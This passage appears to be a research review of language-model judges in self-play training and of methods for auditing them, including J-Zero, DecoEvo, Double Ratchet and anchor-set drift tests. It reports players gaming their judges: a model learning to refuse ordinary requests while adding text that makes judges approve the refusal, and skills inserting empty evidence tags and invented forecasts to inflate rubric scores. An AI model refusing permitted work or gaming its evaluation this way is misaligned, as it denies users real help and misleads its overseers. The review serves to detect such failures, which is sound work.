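The pass rate rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it, while average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 at any point in training. Zhou's main pattern therefore appeared even though the player's reasoning wasn't suppressed. Against the weaker judges, the players also lost accuracy, which barely happened in Zhou's runs.

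Wang also trained both players by rewarding correct answers. The 1.5B player's accuracy rose by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096, so this player could have learned something that it didn't learn from the judges. The 0.5B player showed no clear gain even with this reward, as in Zhou's control.

Larger judges from the same family were fooled less often. Late in the 0.5B player's training, the false-positive rate was 0.99 for the 1.5B judge, 0.86 for the 3B judge and 0.47 for the 7B judge. This qualifies Zhou's conclusion that a bigger judge doesn't restore trustworthy supervision. Still, the 7B judge's rate had roughly tripled from its starting value of 0.16.

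The sampling method can also make a hidden check misleading. After 50 steps against the 3B judge, the 1.5B player's accuracy had risen by 0.23 when it sampled its answers at random from its own probabilities. When it always chose the most probable next token, accuracy had risen by only 0.035, which is within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the player give its most likely answer more consistently. This helps someone who samples at random, but it doesn't mean the player can solve many more problems. An audit therefore has to use the same sampling method throughout and ideally report results for both methods.

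Difficulty matters even when the judge can see the correct answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) taught players to occasionally give the kinds of answers known to fool judges, then trained them against fixed judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 runs on problems that the original model solved about 17% of the time, and in none of 12 runs on problems it solved 76% of the time. The hard problems leave more room for a gap between the judge's score and true accuracy (up to 0.83, compared with 0.24), but Lyu and colleagues give another reason. Their training method gives an accepted answer more weight when few other answers to the same problem succeed. An average over easy and hard problems can therefore hide exploitation of the hard ones.

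### When no answer key exists

The hidden check depends on having a single correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives evidence that a reference text is a poor replacement for it on open-ended tasks. On tasks with one right answer, a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919. On summaries, where many texts are acceptable, the reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, though that increase was barely distinguishable from chance.

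The closest equivalent of Zhou's audit for open-ended tasks uses a stronger model as the outside check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They then kept the judges fixed, trained players against them on general instructions, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

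When the training judge gave a score immediately, the players eventually earned close to full marks from it while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge delayed this but did not prevent it. When the judge reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, which looked like a real gain.

Liu and colleagues then read 100 outputs from one of these players, a Llama 3.1 8B model. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led judges to approve the refusal. This also fooled the outside model, and rewriting that model's instructions to target the behaviour didn't help. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the same player's outputs to a baseline model's in about 90% of comparisons, even though the judge and prompts were different.

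This failure was hard to predict from the judges' agreement on fixed answers. Before the players trained, the 14B judge that scored immediately and the 8B judge that reasoned first agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, at 88 and 89, where 100 is perfect agreement. People noticed this failure by reading the outputs, but trained models can mislead people too.

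## Two systems that change the judge on purpose

The unchanged judges in Zhou's and Wang's experiments accepted more and more wrong answers as players trained against them. One response is to train the judge too, so that it learns to reject the wrong answers the player has learned to get accepted. The judge's own scores can't show whether this has worked, because they rise both when the player improves and when the judge accepts more wrong answers.

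*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system ignores that difference. One language model answered open-ended questions using a written set of strategies, and wrote a marking rubric for each question using a written set of principles. Only these two texts changed, while the model's weights stayed fixed. In one version, a program chose changes to both texts by the score they produced, so it could favour principles that led to easier rubrics. The researchers then marked the final answers against rubrics from five benchmarks not used in the optimisation.

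| Average over five benchmarks | GPT-4o | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| Evaluation kept fixed | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Rubrics chosen by score | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| *DecoEvo* | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

For all three models, choosing rubrics by score worked worse than keeping the evaluation fixed, and for GPT-4o it worked worse than doing nothing. *DecoEvo* uses two audits instead of the total score to decide whether to accept new principles for writing rubrics. For the first audit, it collects pairs of answers that the current rubric marks almost equally, and the model picks the better answer before seeing the rubric. The program saves these verdicts and checks whether rubrics written under the new principles separate the saved pairs more often. The second audit checks whether the rubrics cover what the task requires. The program accepts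 the new principles only if one audit improves and neither gets much worse. Because the same model writes and audits the rubrics, it can miss the same faults twice, so the higher marks under the benchmarks' own rubrics are stronger evidence than the audits.

### How J-Zero trains its judge

J-Zero, which Chu and colleagues published in August 2026, also keeps the judge's scores out of the judge's training labels. It has three roles: a Challenger that writes hard tasks, a Solver that is the player, and a Judge. The Challenger loses reward for repetitive tasks, and the Solver trains on the tasks where its scores vary most.

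In the main experiments, the Challenger and Solver start from a Qwen3 base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The Judge starts from Skywork-Reward-V2, a released reward model with 8 billion parameters that Skywork's developers had already trained on curated preferences. The "zero data" in the paper's title therefore describes the loop, not the Judge's starting point.

The Judge then learns from two kinds of answer pairs, in equal numbers:

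- In a role pair, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task. The Solver's answer counts as better, because the Solver has trained to answer tasks and the Challenger has only trained to make them hard.
- In a subtask pair, the Challenger splits a task into three to five simpler parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

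Training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss,

loss = −log σ[J(better answer) − J(worse answer)]

where J is the Judge's raw score and σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers score 2 and 1 in the right order, the loss is 0.31. In the wrong order it is 1.31, so the update mostly corrects pairs that the Judge ranks against their labels.

The Judge's scores affect the answers in its training pairs, though not the labels. If the Judge overrates long answers, the Solver learns to write longer ones, while the Challenger gets no such training. In the next batch of role pairs, the answer labelled better then tends to be the longer one, and the Judge comes to favour length even more. Subtask pairs could have a similar effect, because an answer assembled from five parts will often be longer than a single attempt. The instructions for combining the parts do discourage unnecessary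 length.

### How often the labels are right

Chu and colleagues checked the labels with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. They showed it each pair in both orders and dropped pairs on which its two verdicts disagreed. Claude agreed with 87.9% of the role labels at first and about 66% later. The researchers attribute the fall to harder tasks, on which both models wrote weak answers. For subtask pairs, agreement was only 21.1% in the first round, first passed 50% in the fourth and later reached roughly 70% to 80%.

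Claude's verdicts contradicted nearly four in five of the first subtask labels. The Judge trained on equal numbers of role and subtask pairs, so only about 55% of its first-round labels were right by the same measure, barely better than chance. Chu and colleagues argue that role pairs provide the signal early and subtask pairs take over later. But the program mixes both kinds from the start and doesn't give the unreliable subtask pairs less weight.

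One of their comparisons makes the early errors harder to interpret. When they removed the role pairs, the Judge trained only on subtask pairs, including those from the early rounds. The player still finished at 19.55 on open-ended tasks, compared with 16.37 under a frozen judge. If the early labels were as unreliable in that run, correct labels can't fully explain why training the Judge helped. Later labels may have undone the damage, especially since each round's update used only about 500 pairs. Claude may also have undervalued the combined answers.

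The check also can't show what the Judge learned from the correct labels. Claude had instructions to heavily penalise broken answers, such as those that repeated themselves or included stray pieces of the prompt. If the Challenger often wrote such answers, agreement on the role pairs could be high even if the Judge learned little from them beyond how to recognise broken text. Claude flagged these answers, but Chu and colleagues don't report how many there were.

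### Testing the judge on a separate benchmark

Chu and colleagues also tested the Judge from every round on RM-Bench, a public benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The pairs stay the same and come from outside the loop, so a change in accuracy must come from the Judge. Average accuracy rose steadily from 92.61% to 93.95%, so the Judge made 18% fewer errors.

RM-Bench also separates quality from presentation. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. In normal pairs, style favours neither answer.

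| | First judge | Last judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 97.40% | 96.66% | −0.74 |
| Normal pairs | – | – | +0.01 |
| Hard pairs | 85.08% | 89.85% | +4.77 |

The whole improvement comes from the hard pairs. This is good evidence against the worst version of the length example, in which the Judge increasingly favours polish, because such a judge would do worse on hard pairs. But accuracy on normal pairs didn't change, so with style held equal, the last Judge was no better than the first at telling good answers from bad. The results fit a judge that gives less weight to style, which is useful, but they don't show that it can recognise finer differences in quality. Chu and colleagues' explanation for J-Zero's progress depends on that ability.

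A separate benchmark also can't measure how the Judge handles the Solver's current answers. Zhou's frozen judge accepted more wrong answers only because the player had changed, so its RM-Bench score would have stayed the same. Ranking tests such as RM-Bench also can't detect whether a judge has become more lenient.

### The same loop with a frozen judge

The most direct way to test the effect of training the Judge is to rerun the loop without that training. Chu and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter player and Judges of two sizes. The verifiable score averages tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction-following, and the open-ended score averages three benchmarks.

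| | Verifiable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Player before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8B judge, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B judge, trained | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B judge, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B judge, trained | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Training the Judge raised both scores at both sizes, but the gain with the frozen 8B judge was still 82% of the full system's gain on verifiable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The verifiable scores are stronger evidence that the player improved because they are based mainly on known answers and rules that a program can check.

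The frozen run kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, which Chu and colleagues attribute to a limit they expect from any fixed judge. The smaller judge's results don't fit this explanation well. If a frozen judge's ability limits the player, a 3B judge should impose a lower limit than an 8B judge from the same family. But on open-ended tasks, the player trained with the frozen 3B judge finished 3.2 points higher than the one trained with the frozen 8B judge. That gap is about as large as the benefit of training either judge (4.4 and 2.8 points). Chu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so any of these differences may be partly due to chance.

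The stopping rule adds another uncertainty. The researchers stopped each run when its average on either group of benchmarks began to fall and reported the last checkpoint before the fall, so they chose the stopping point using the same tests they reported. This can inflate any run's score, but it can also end a run too soon if scores dip by chance before improving further. That risk makes the claim that competing methods peak after two rounds especially uncertain. J-Zero's own scores rose in both groups for ten rounds in a row, which is unlikely to be chance alone. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in *DecoEvo* by selecting changes on validation questions and reporting results only on a separate test set.

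The open-ended scores also depend on other model judges. Qwen3.6 27B judged AlpacaEval and the harder Arena-Hard prompts, and Gemma 4 31B judged the creative writing. About two-thirds of the open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where the player's length-controlled win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. On Arena-Hard, which uses stronger opponents, the win rates rose from 2.5% to 4.8% and from 0.9% to 2.2%. In Elo points, the three gains are roughly 310, 120 and 160, so all three scores rose, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the test. No human readers compared the answers, which matters because refusals fooled several judges in Liu and colleagues' study.

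The choice of player made a large difference too. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, J-Zero raised the verifiable score by 1.9 points and the open-ended score by only 0.35. Perhaps much of the gain in the main experiments came from teaching a base model to behave like an assistant. But the Llama model is also smaller and from another family, so to test this we'd need to run J-Zero on the instruction-trained version of Qwen3 4B.

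Even a reliable gain for the player wouldn't prove that the Judge had improved. In Sarr's toy experiment, slower judge updates produced a better player than a frozen judge did, even though the updated judge's ranking was less accurate.

### Scoring the same outputs with two judges

Chu and colleagues don't report how Judges from different rounds score the same saved Solver answers. Neither the RM-Bench results nor the label check shows how the first and last Judges differ on the loop's outputs.

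In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) included this kind of comparison for a different system. Their player is an agent program, the code that controls how a language model uses tools and reacts to failures. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they first rewrote a judge's code to predict the true rewards of clothing tasks. They then froze the judge and used it to guide changes to the agent program on tasks for other products, hiding the true rewards until the search was over.

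Because the attempts were saved, the researchers could later run different judges on them and compare each score with the true reward. A judge with a fixed rubric was wrong by an average of 0.16 on unseen clothing tasks and by about 0.22 on the other products. Its error on the other products was nearly the same whether it or the rewritten judge had guided the search, so these new products were harder for it to assess in either case.

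On new shopping tasks, programs developed from scratch with the rewritten judge earned an average reward of 0.79, versus 0.70 with the fixed judge. The difference is about 3.4 times its standard error, over five runs with each judge. When development started from a program that had already improved on clothing tasks, the difference was only 0.025, or 1.5 standard errors.

Teng and colleagues also found that the better judge helped mostly during the search, when its scores and comments led to better candidate programs. In the searches from scratch, the fixed judge chose programs that were on average only 0.008 below the best one available, while the final gap between the two conditions on those tasks was 0.083. Better choices at the end therefore explain at most about a tenth of the gap.

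The comparison isn't quite a before-and-after test, because the fixed judge was not the starting version of the rewritten one. J-Zero's mathematics benchmarks would allow a cleaner test. The Judge from every round would score the same right and wrong Solver answers to each problem, and the result would be the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher. If that share was higher for later Judges on answers from late rounds, the Judge would have improved where the loop depends on it.

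### A judge made of fault detectors

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge whose changes people can read. The system, Double Ratchet, improves a language model's "skills", short pieces of written guidance that the model consults during a task, without changing the model's weights. One loop writes skills from failed attempts and retires those that don't help. A second loop develops the judge, called the metric in the paper, which decides which training attempts have failed. Claude Opus 4.7 fills every role in both loops.

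The metric combines small detectors, each of which checks for one fault. One detector for database queries, for example, checks for a missing instruction to group the results. A detector can report a fault, report none, or abstain. The metric may fail an output if any detector reports a fault, if all of them do, or if a set number do. An output that passes may still have faults that no detector checks for.

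When the metric passes an answer known to be bad, a language model can write a new detector for that type of fault. The detector must flag at least half of the cases that prompted it and none of the known good answers. Most proposals failed this test, and the final metrics contained one to three detectors each.

The program chooses between combinations with the formula

selection score = A × B^w − λ × size

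Here A is the metric's agreement with labels on ten reference items, and B is its agreement with the majority of detectors on unlabelled outputs. The constant w sets the weight of that majority, and λ sets the penalty for complexity. Suppose w is 1 and there is no penalty. A metric that matches nine of the ten labels and 80% of the majority verdicts scores 0.72, while one that matches all ten labels but only 60% of the majority verdicts scores 0.60. B therefore lowers the scores of metrics that merely memorise the ten items, but it can't correct a mistake that most detectors share.

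### Three sets of data

Double Ratchet divides its tasks into three sets:

- The training set has 59 to 73 tasks without labels. The player practises on them, and the metric grades its attempts.
- The development set has ten tasks with reference answers, half of its items good and half bad. A language model compares each output with the reference to produce the pass or fail label.
- The locked test set has 40 to 48 tasks with the best available measure of quality: hidden program tests, correct query results or, for written reports, a rubric score.

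With only ten items, a metric that matches nine could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection for reports, using four, six and eight items, and found similar agreement on the test set: 0.87 to 0.88, compared with 0.85 for all ten. But a nearly ideal combination was already among the first candidates for that task, so finding it required little evidence.

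Zhang and colleagues' claim that no loop ever reads the locked set holds for the loop that develops the metric, but not fully for the skill loop, which uses test scores to decide when to return to an earlier set of skills. The main results also use the highest test score from each run. A test set is properly locked only if nobody uses it to choose what to keep or which round to report.

### What the retained gain measures

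To measure success, Zhang and colleagues ran the same skill loop with the true tests, or with the rubric for reports, as its judge. They then calculated how much of that reference loop's gain Double Ratchet achieved with its own metric:

retention = Double Ratchet's gain / reference loop's gain

Retention was 106% for Python programs, 110% for database queries and 88% for reports. With three runs of each, the first two figures are within the margin of error of 100%.

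Using peak scores pushes this ratio towards 100%. Zhang and colleagues put the noise in each round's test score at nearly five percentage points. If that is the standard deviation, the best of 100 independent rounds would be about 12.5 points above the average even if nothing had improved. If the real gains were 10 points for the reference loop and 5 for Double Ratchet, adding 12.5 to both would raise the retention from 50% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues also report averages over the last ten rounds, which largely avoid this problem, but the 88–110% range comes from the peaks.

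High retention doesn't require a good metric either. The database query task had the highest retention, even though its final metric agreed with the true result only half the time, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues explain that a failed attempt comes with an error message, which helps the model write a useful skill even if the pass and fail labels are unreliable.

The same task shows how a metric can become less accurate as the player improves. At first, most faulty queries didn't run, and the metric's agreement with the truth was 0.85. After the researchers gave the player a full description of the database, its remaining mistakes were mostly queries that ran normally but returned wrong values. Simple detectors couldn't catch those mistakes, so agreement fell to 0.50.

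### Removing the anchor guards

Two rules tie the metric to its reference items. A candidate can't be selected if it gives no usable verdict on those items, or if it passes everything, fails everything or always abstains. Zhang and colleagues call these rules anchor guards, and reran the system without them.

Without the guards, the metric collapsed in all three runs on the report task. The program selected a detector that almost never reported a fault. This detector had a perfect selection score because the lack of a verdict didn't count against it. The metric then passed 94% to 100% of the player's training attempts, compared with 75% to 83% with the guards on. Judged by the pass rate alone, the player would have seemed to succeed at nearly everything.

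In another version, the researchers kept the anchor guards but removed the entry test for new detectors and the rule for retiring useless ones. That metric stayed about as accurate as before, because the program never selected the bad detectors. The anchor guards therefore kept the metric working, but the experiment removed both guards at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The player's test scores were no lower without the guards. Practice on unfiltered attempts still produced useful skills, so neither those scores nor the retention figure could have revealed that the metric had stopped working. The same failure may do more harm in other systems. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that retiring bad skills depends on an unbiased signal of which ones failed, which a judge that passes nearly everything can't provide.

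Choosing a judge by its agreement with human labels can also favor one with no rubric. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prototype in which a model rewrote the judge's prompt and replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The program couldn't read the judge's replies, so it silently recorded a score of 3 each time. The previous judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the human scores on average. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, the program promoted the empty prompt, and only a human check caught the mistake. Testing whether good and bad answers received different scores would have exposed the problem immediately.

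### Skills that gamed the rubric

The report task has no true measure of quality. Its rubric score depended partly on the number of tags linking statements to evidence, and exploiting this produced part of the 0.26 gain in the first runs. The skills led the player to write tags in place of the numbers they were meant to support. At the peak, about 30% of tags had no number beside them. The player also invented confident forecasts because the rubric rewarded a decisive style.

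The problem showed up when an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each new report with the one the player had written before any skills existed. It judged each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. It preferred the old report in 88% of the decided pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then added a detector for empty tags, those without numbers, and rewrote the feedback the player received about its mistakes. In new runs, the share of empty tags fell to about 1%, and the rubric score rose further. The outside judge still preferred the old reports almost as often as before. In its explanations, it objected to the tags themselves, which the reporting system requires and later converts into normal text. The researchers therefore wrote new instructions for the judge that explained the format but still treated empty tags and invented figures as faults. They then had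 it compare the same saved reports again.

| New reports' win rate against the old ones | General instructions | Instructions that explain the format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

This is the full table of players against judges that J-Zero lacks. The win rate rose by 64.8 points from the top left to the bottom right. If the instructions change first, the judge accounts for 39.3 points of that rise and the repair for 25.5. If the repair comes first, the judge accounts for 64.4 points and the repair for only 0.4. Under the general instructions, the judge rejected nearly every report with visible tags, so the repair could make almost no difference.

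Under the new instructions, the unrepaired reports only matched the old ones, so the early rise of 0.26 in the rubric score didn't correspond to better reports overall. The 77% figure also needs care because it covers three versions of the loop, apparently including the one without anchor guards, and leaves out ties. The new instructions also name the fault that the repair removed, which makes a higher win rate likely.

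The researchers wrote those instructions after seeing the first verdicts, and the change alone raised the unrepaired reports' win rate from 12% to 52%. They had a good reason for the change, because the judge had misunderstood real format rules. But loosening the instructions to get a better result would produce the same jump. People who know the format could test the new instructions by comparing a sample of the saved reports, without knowing which version wrote each one, and checking which set of instructions makes the judge agree with them more often.

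## An anchor set that tells a changed judge from a changed system

Zhang and colleagues could separate the effect of their judge's new instructions from the effect of the repair because they made both changes themselves and kept the old reports. A company that uses another firm's model as its judge may not know that the judge has changed. Li's *Who Drifted* (June 2026) deals with this by having the current judge regularly re-score an anchor set, a fixed set of items with human labels. Because the items and labels stay the same, any change in the result must come from the judge.

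Li studied how to monitor deployed products and did not train models by self-play. Much of the method also applies to self-play, but some of its assumptions fail when the player and judge both change every round.

### Judges that change without notice

Companies that use a language model to judge their product's answers usually access it through a supplier's API, and the supplier can replace the model without telling them.

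*Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a publicly undisclosed change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards its users. The model's weights needn't change, because a change to a safety filter also counts. A company can also shift its own judge's verdicts by editing the judge's instructions. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that such edits, which people often treat as harmless tidying, can change an evaluation's conclusions.

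Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes in 189 models served by ten suppliers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none in the 19 OpenAI models. Two suppliers didn't answer the researchers' questions and two declined to give details, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

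This check costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it can't show whether a judge's verdicts have changed, because new hardware can also shift the probabilities. An anchor set measures the verdicts directly.

### Betting that the judge has moved

Li's anchor process has five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor. A program subtracts the human labels from the scores and takes the average gap as the baseline. A judge that has always been more generous than people therefore causes no alarm.
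2. During monitoring, the program draws a random anchor after every few product answers, and the current judge scores it.
3. The program converts the gap between this score and the human label to a number between 0 and 1.
4. It bets part of an imaginary sum, the wealth, that the gap has moved away from the baseline. The wealth starts at 1.
5. It raises an alarm if the wealth reaches a set threshold.

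For a bet that the judge has become stricter, the update is

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (baseline − gap)]

where λ is the size of the stake. A second process reverses the sign to bet that the judge has become more lenient. The program calculates λ from earlier gaps only, so it can't adjust a bet after seeing the result, and it caps λ so that the wealth never becomes negative.

In the following invented example, marks run from 0 to 4, and the gap is 0.5 plus one-eighth of the difference between the judge's mark and the human mark. The baseline is 0.55, so on average the original judge marked 0.4 points higher than people did. The stake stays at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

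| Anchor | Judge's mark | Human mark | Gap | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.375 | 1.175 | 1.175 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.500 | 1.050 | 1.234 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.925 | 1.141 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.175 | 1.341 |

The second anchor increases the wealth even though the judge's score matches the human label, because the original judge would on average have given a higher score. If the wealth kept growing at this rate, it would reach 100 after about 63 anchors.

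### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. A monitoring program may run hundreds of tests. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with confidence intervals, which may lose their claimed 95% coverage if researchers keep updating them and use them to decide when to stop.

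Li tested a common version, the rolling z-test, which after every new anchor compares the most recent gaps with the baseline. It raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% in a second dataset. Successive tests share most of their data, so they aren't independent, but each one still adds another chance of a false alarm.

The betting process avoids this because every bet is fair if the judge hasn't changed. An unchanged judge's gaps average 0.55 in the example, so the multiplier averages exactly 1. If a gambler starts a fair game with 1 and stops on reaching 100, the gambler's average final wealth can't exceed 1. If the probability of reaching 100 is p, those successes alone contribute 100 × p to the average, so p can't exceed 1%. This limit holds however often the gambler checks the total and however long the game lasts. Statisticians call a test with this property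 anytime-valid.

Li's first dataset has five marking criteria and two directions of change, which makes ten betting processes. With a threshold of 100 for each, the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

This protection slows detection. On the second dataset, the z-test typically detected a stricter judge after 72 product answers and the betting process after 205. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley detector, an older method, and set its threshold using streams without a change. It kept false alarms to 8% and 3% on the two datasets but caught a subtle change of judge in only 8% and 40% of runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting process.

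### Choosing between "none", "system" and "judge"

A separate group of bets follows the product's own scores and raises an alarm when they fall. A stricter judge lowers these scores too, so a product alarm doesn't show which of the two has changed. Li therefore adds a guard window, a fixed number of further product answers during which the program waits for the anchors. There are three possible verdicts:

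- "None" means that neither group of bets has raised an alarm.
- "System" means that the product alarm went off and the guard window ended without an anchor alarm.
- "Judge" means that the anchor alarm went off, either first or within the guard window.

If both the judge and the product have changed, the intended verdict is "judge". The product alarm depends on that judge's scores, so Li recommends setting a new baseline before trusting the alarm again.

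The method wrongly identifies the product as the cause when the product alarm comes first and the anchors don't show the change within the guard window. A wider window makes this error less likely, and it can't raise the risk of wrongly identifying the judge as the cause above 10%, because changing the product doesn't affect the anchors.

### Detection and attribution on two datasets

Li used about 1,500 chatbot answers from the public dataset HelpSteer2 and about 1,500 summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR, another public dataset. Both datasets include human ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the original judge. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. Li ran every condition 60 times. A cheaper model scored all the items, and the judge scored 30% of them. After every five items, the judge also re-scored one of 200 anchors.

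In the first real change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the judge and raised average marks by up to 0.29 on the 0–4 scale. The verdict was "judge" in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR. The median delays were 498 and 555 items respectively, or roughly 100 to 110 anchor scores. Li's comparison of detectors gives 97% for HelpSteer2 instead of 100%, which would fit if two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

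The change in scores was not attributed to the product in any run, but this was an easy test of attribution because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

The second change was harder to attribute. Li kept the same model but told it to mark strictly and to choose the lower mark when unsure between two. The table shows how often the verdict was "judge".

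| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Li describes the last result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results list only 120 such runs. In half of them, the product had also got worse, and "judge" still counted as the correct verdict. A company that took "judge" to mean its product was fine would have missed a real decline in those runs. Where only the judge had changed, the method was right in 57 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 60 on TL;DR.

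When only the product became worse, the method attributed the decline to the product in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It attributed the decline to the judge in two runs on each dataset and failed to detect it in the rest.

### How many anchors are needed

Detection depended heavily on how many anchors there were and how often the judge scored them. The table shows how often Li's method detected the more lenient judge.

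| Anchors | Frequency | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | One per 5 items | 100% | 83% |

Li varied both settings together, so the table can't separate their effects. Frequency probably mattered more, since it determines how much evidence arrives. In the first row, the judge scored about 45 anchors after the change, and in the last row it scored about 180.

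Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong verdict. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by about one mark in four and used 50 anchors at one per 20 items, with a guard window of 50. The method then wrongly reported a change in the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. Evidence from the product monitor accumulated much faster than evidence from the anchors.

The main set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, and the anchors made up about a third of the set-up's cost. Li's cheapest version cost 21% of the same baseline but missed most real declines in the product.

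### What a fixed set can miss

An anchor alarm is good evidence that the judge has changed, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that it hasn't. Li combines all topics in one process, so a change that affects only programming questions takes longer to detect. The process also tracks average gaps, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Zhang and Yang compared two versions of Google's Gemma as judges of research proposals. The newer version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the strongest. These shifts largely cancelled out, so across the whole pool the newer version was stricter by only 0.11, which is within the margin of error.

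The choice of anchors also affected the size of the measured change. Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors included equal numbers of proposals deliberately chosen as sound or flawed. The newer Gemma was stricter by 0.30 on these anchors, which overstated the change on the wider pool. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on the anchors and by 0.73 on the wider pool, so here the anchors understated the change.

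Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. They first check whether most scores have collapsed onto one value or the judge no longer separates good items from bad. If either has happened, the judge should not be used. If the ranking has changed by more than the judge's ordinary variation, they recommend re-scoring the old items or keeping the old judge. Recalibration is enough only when the scores have shifted together. For judges that work normally, they set a minimum of about 24 anchors, chosen to cover different levels of quality.

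Human labels can also go out of date, because people's standards change. Li recommends labelling the anchors again from time to time.

### Fewer rounds and a known change

In self-play, researchers usually know when the judge changes, because their own training changes it. They still need to know how its verdicts have changed and whether it agrees with people more or less than before.

A run of five rounds also needs no betting process. Before each round, the researchers can score every anchor with both the old and new judges and compare the two scores item by item. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the average change has a standard error of 0.014, so a shift of 0.05 would be easy to detect. Testing each of the five rounds at the 1% level keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. The researchers also need no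 guard window, since they can wait for the anchor results before using the new judge. Betting is still useful when the judge changes at every training step and the researchers want to stop the run as soon as the judge drifts.

This comparison can detect drift without human labels. Even in Li's method, the labels cancel out of the average change, because the program subtracts the same labels before and after. The labels reduce the noise from drawing good and bad items at random. In self-play, they are mainly useful for showing whether the new judge has moved towards human opinion or away from it.

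Li's three verdicts are less useful here because player and judge both change in most rounds, so the rule would return "judge" nearly every time and give no information about the player. The two-term split from the start of this report is more useful because it measures the size of each change. The product monitor would also need to watch for rising scores, since the danger in self-play is that scores rise without the player improving.

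A judge that shows no drift on the anchors can still be exploited, like Zhou's frozen judge, so researchers also need human labels on the player's latest outputs.

### Outputs that the old anchors do not contain

A player can learn to write in ways that no anchor represents. For instance, it might start ending its answers with a false claim to have checked them. If the judge becomes more lenient towards such claims, its scores on the old anchors may not change.

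Researchers who add a few new anchors to a large old set need to report results by type of output, because the overall average can hide a change in how the judge scores the new ones. Suppose 10 of 200 anchors contain the false claim, and the new judge scores those 10 higher by 0.30 and the rest the same. The overall average rises by only 0.015, about one standard error in the earlier example. The average for the 10 anchors rises by 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the change is easy to detect. If researchers test many types of output, they need to use a stricter significance level.

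Researchers can keep the anchor set relevant by having people label a sample of the player's outputs after each round and adding it to the old anchors. The saved starting judge also has to score the new items to give them a baseline. Keeping the original anchors lets researchers compare the first round directly with the last.

### Keeping anchors out of training

A judge that has learned the anchors' labels can match them perfectly while its other verdicts drift. The anchor test then makes the judge look stable or even improving when it isn't.

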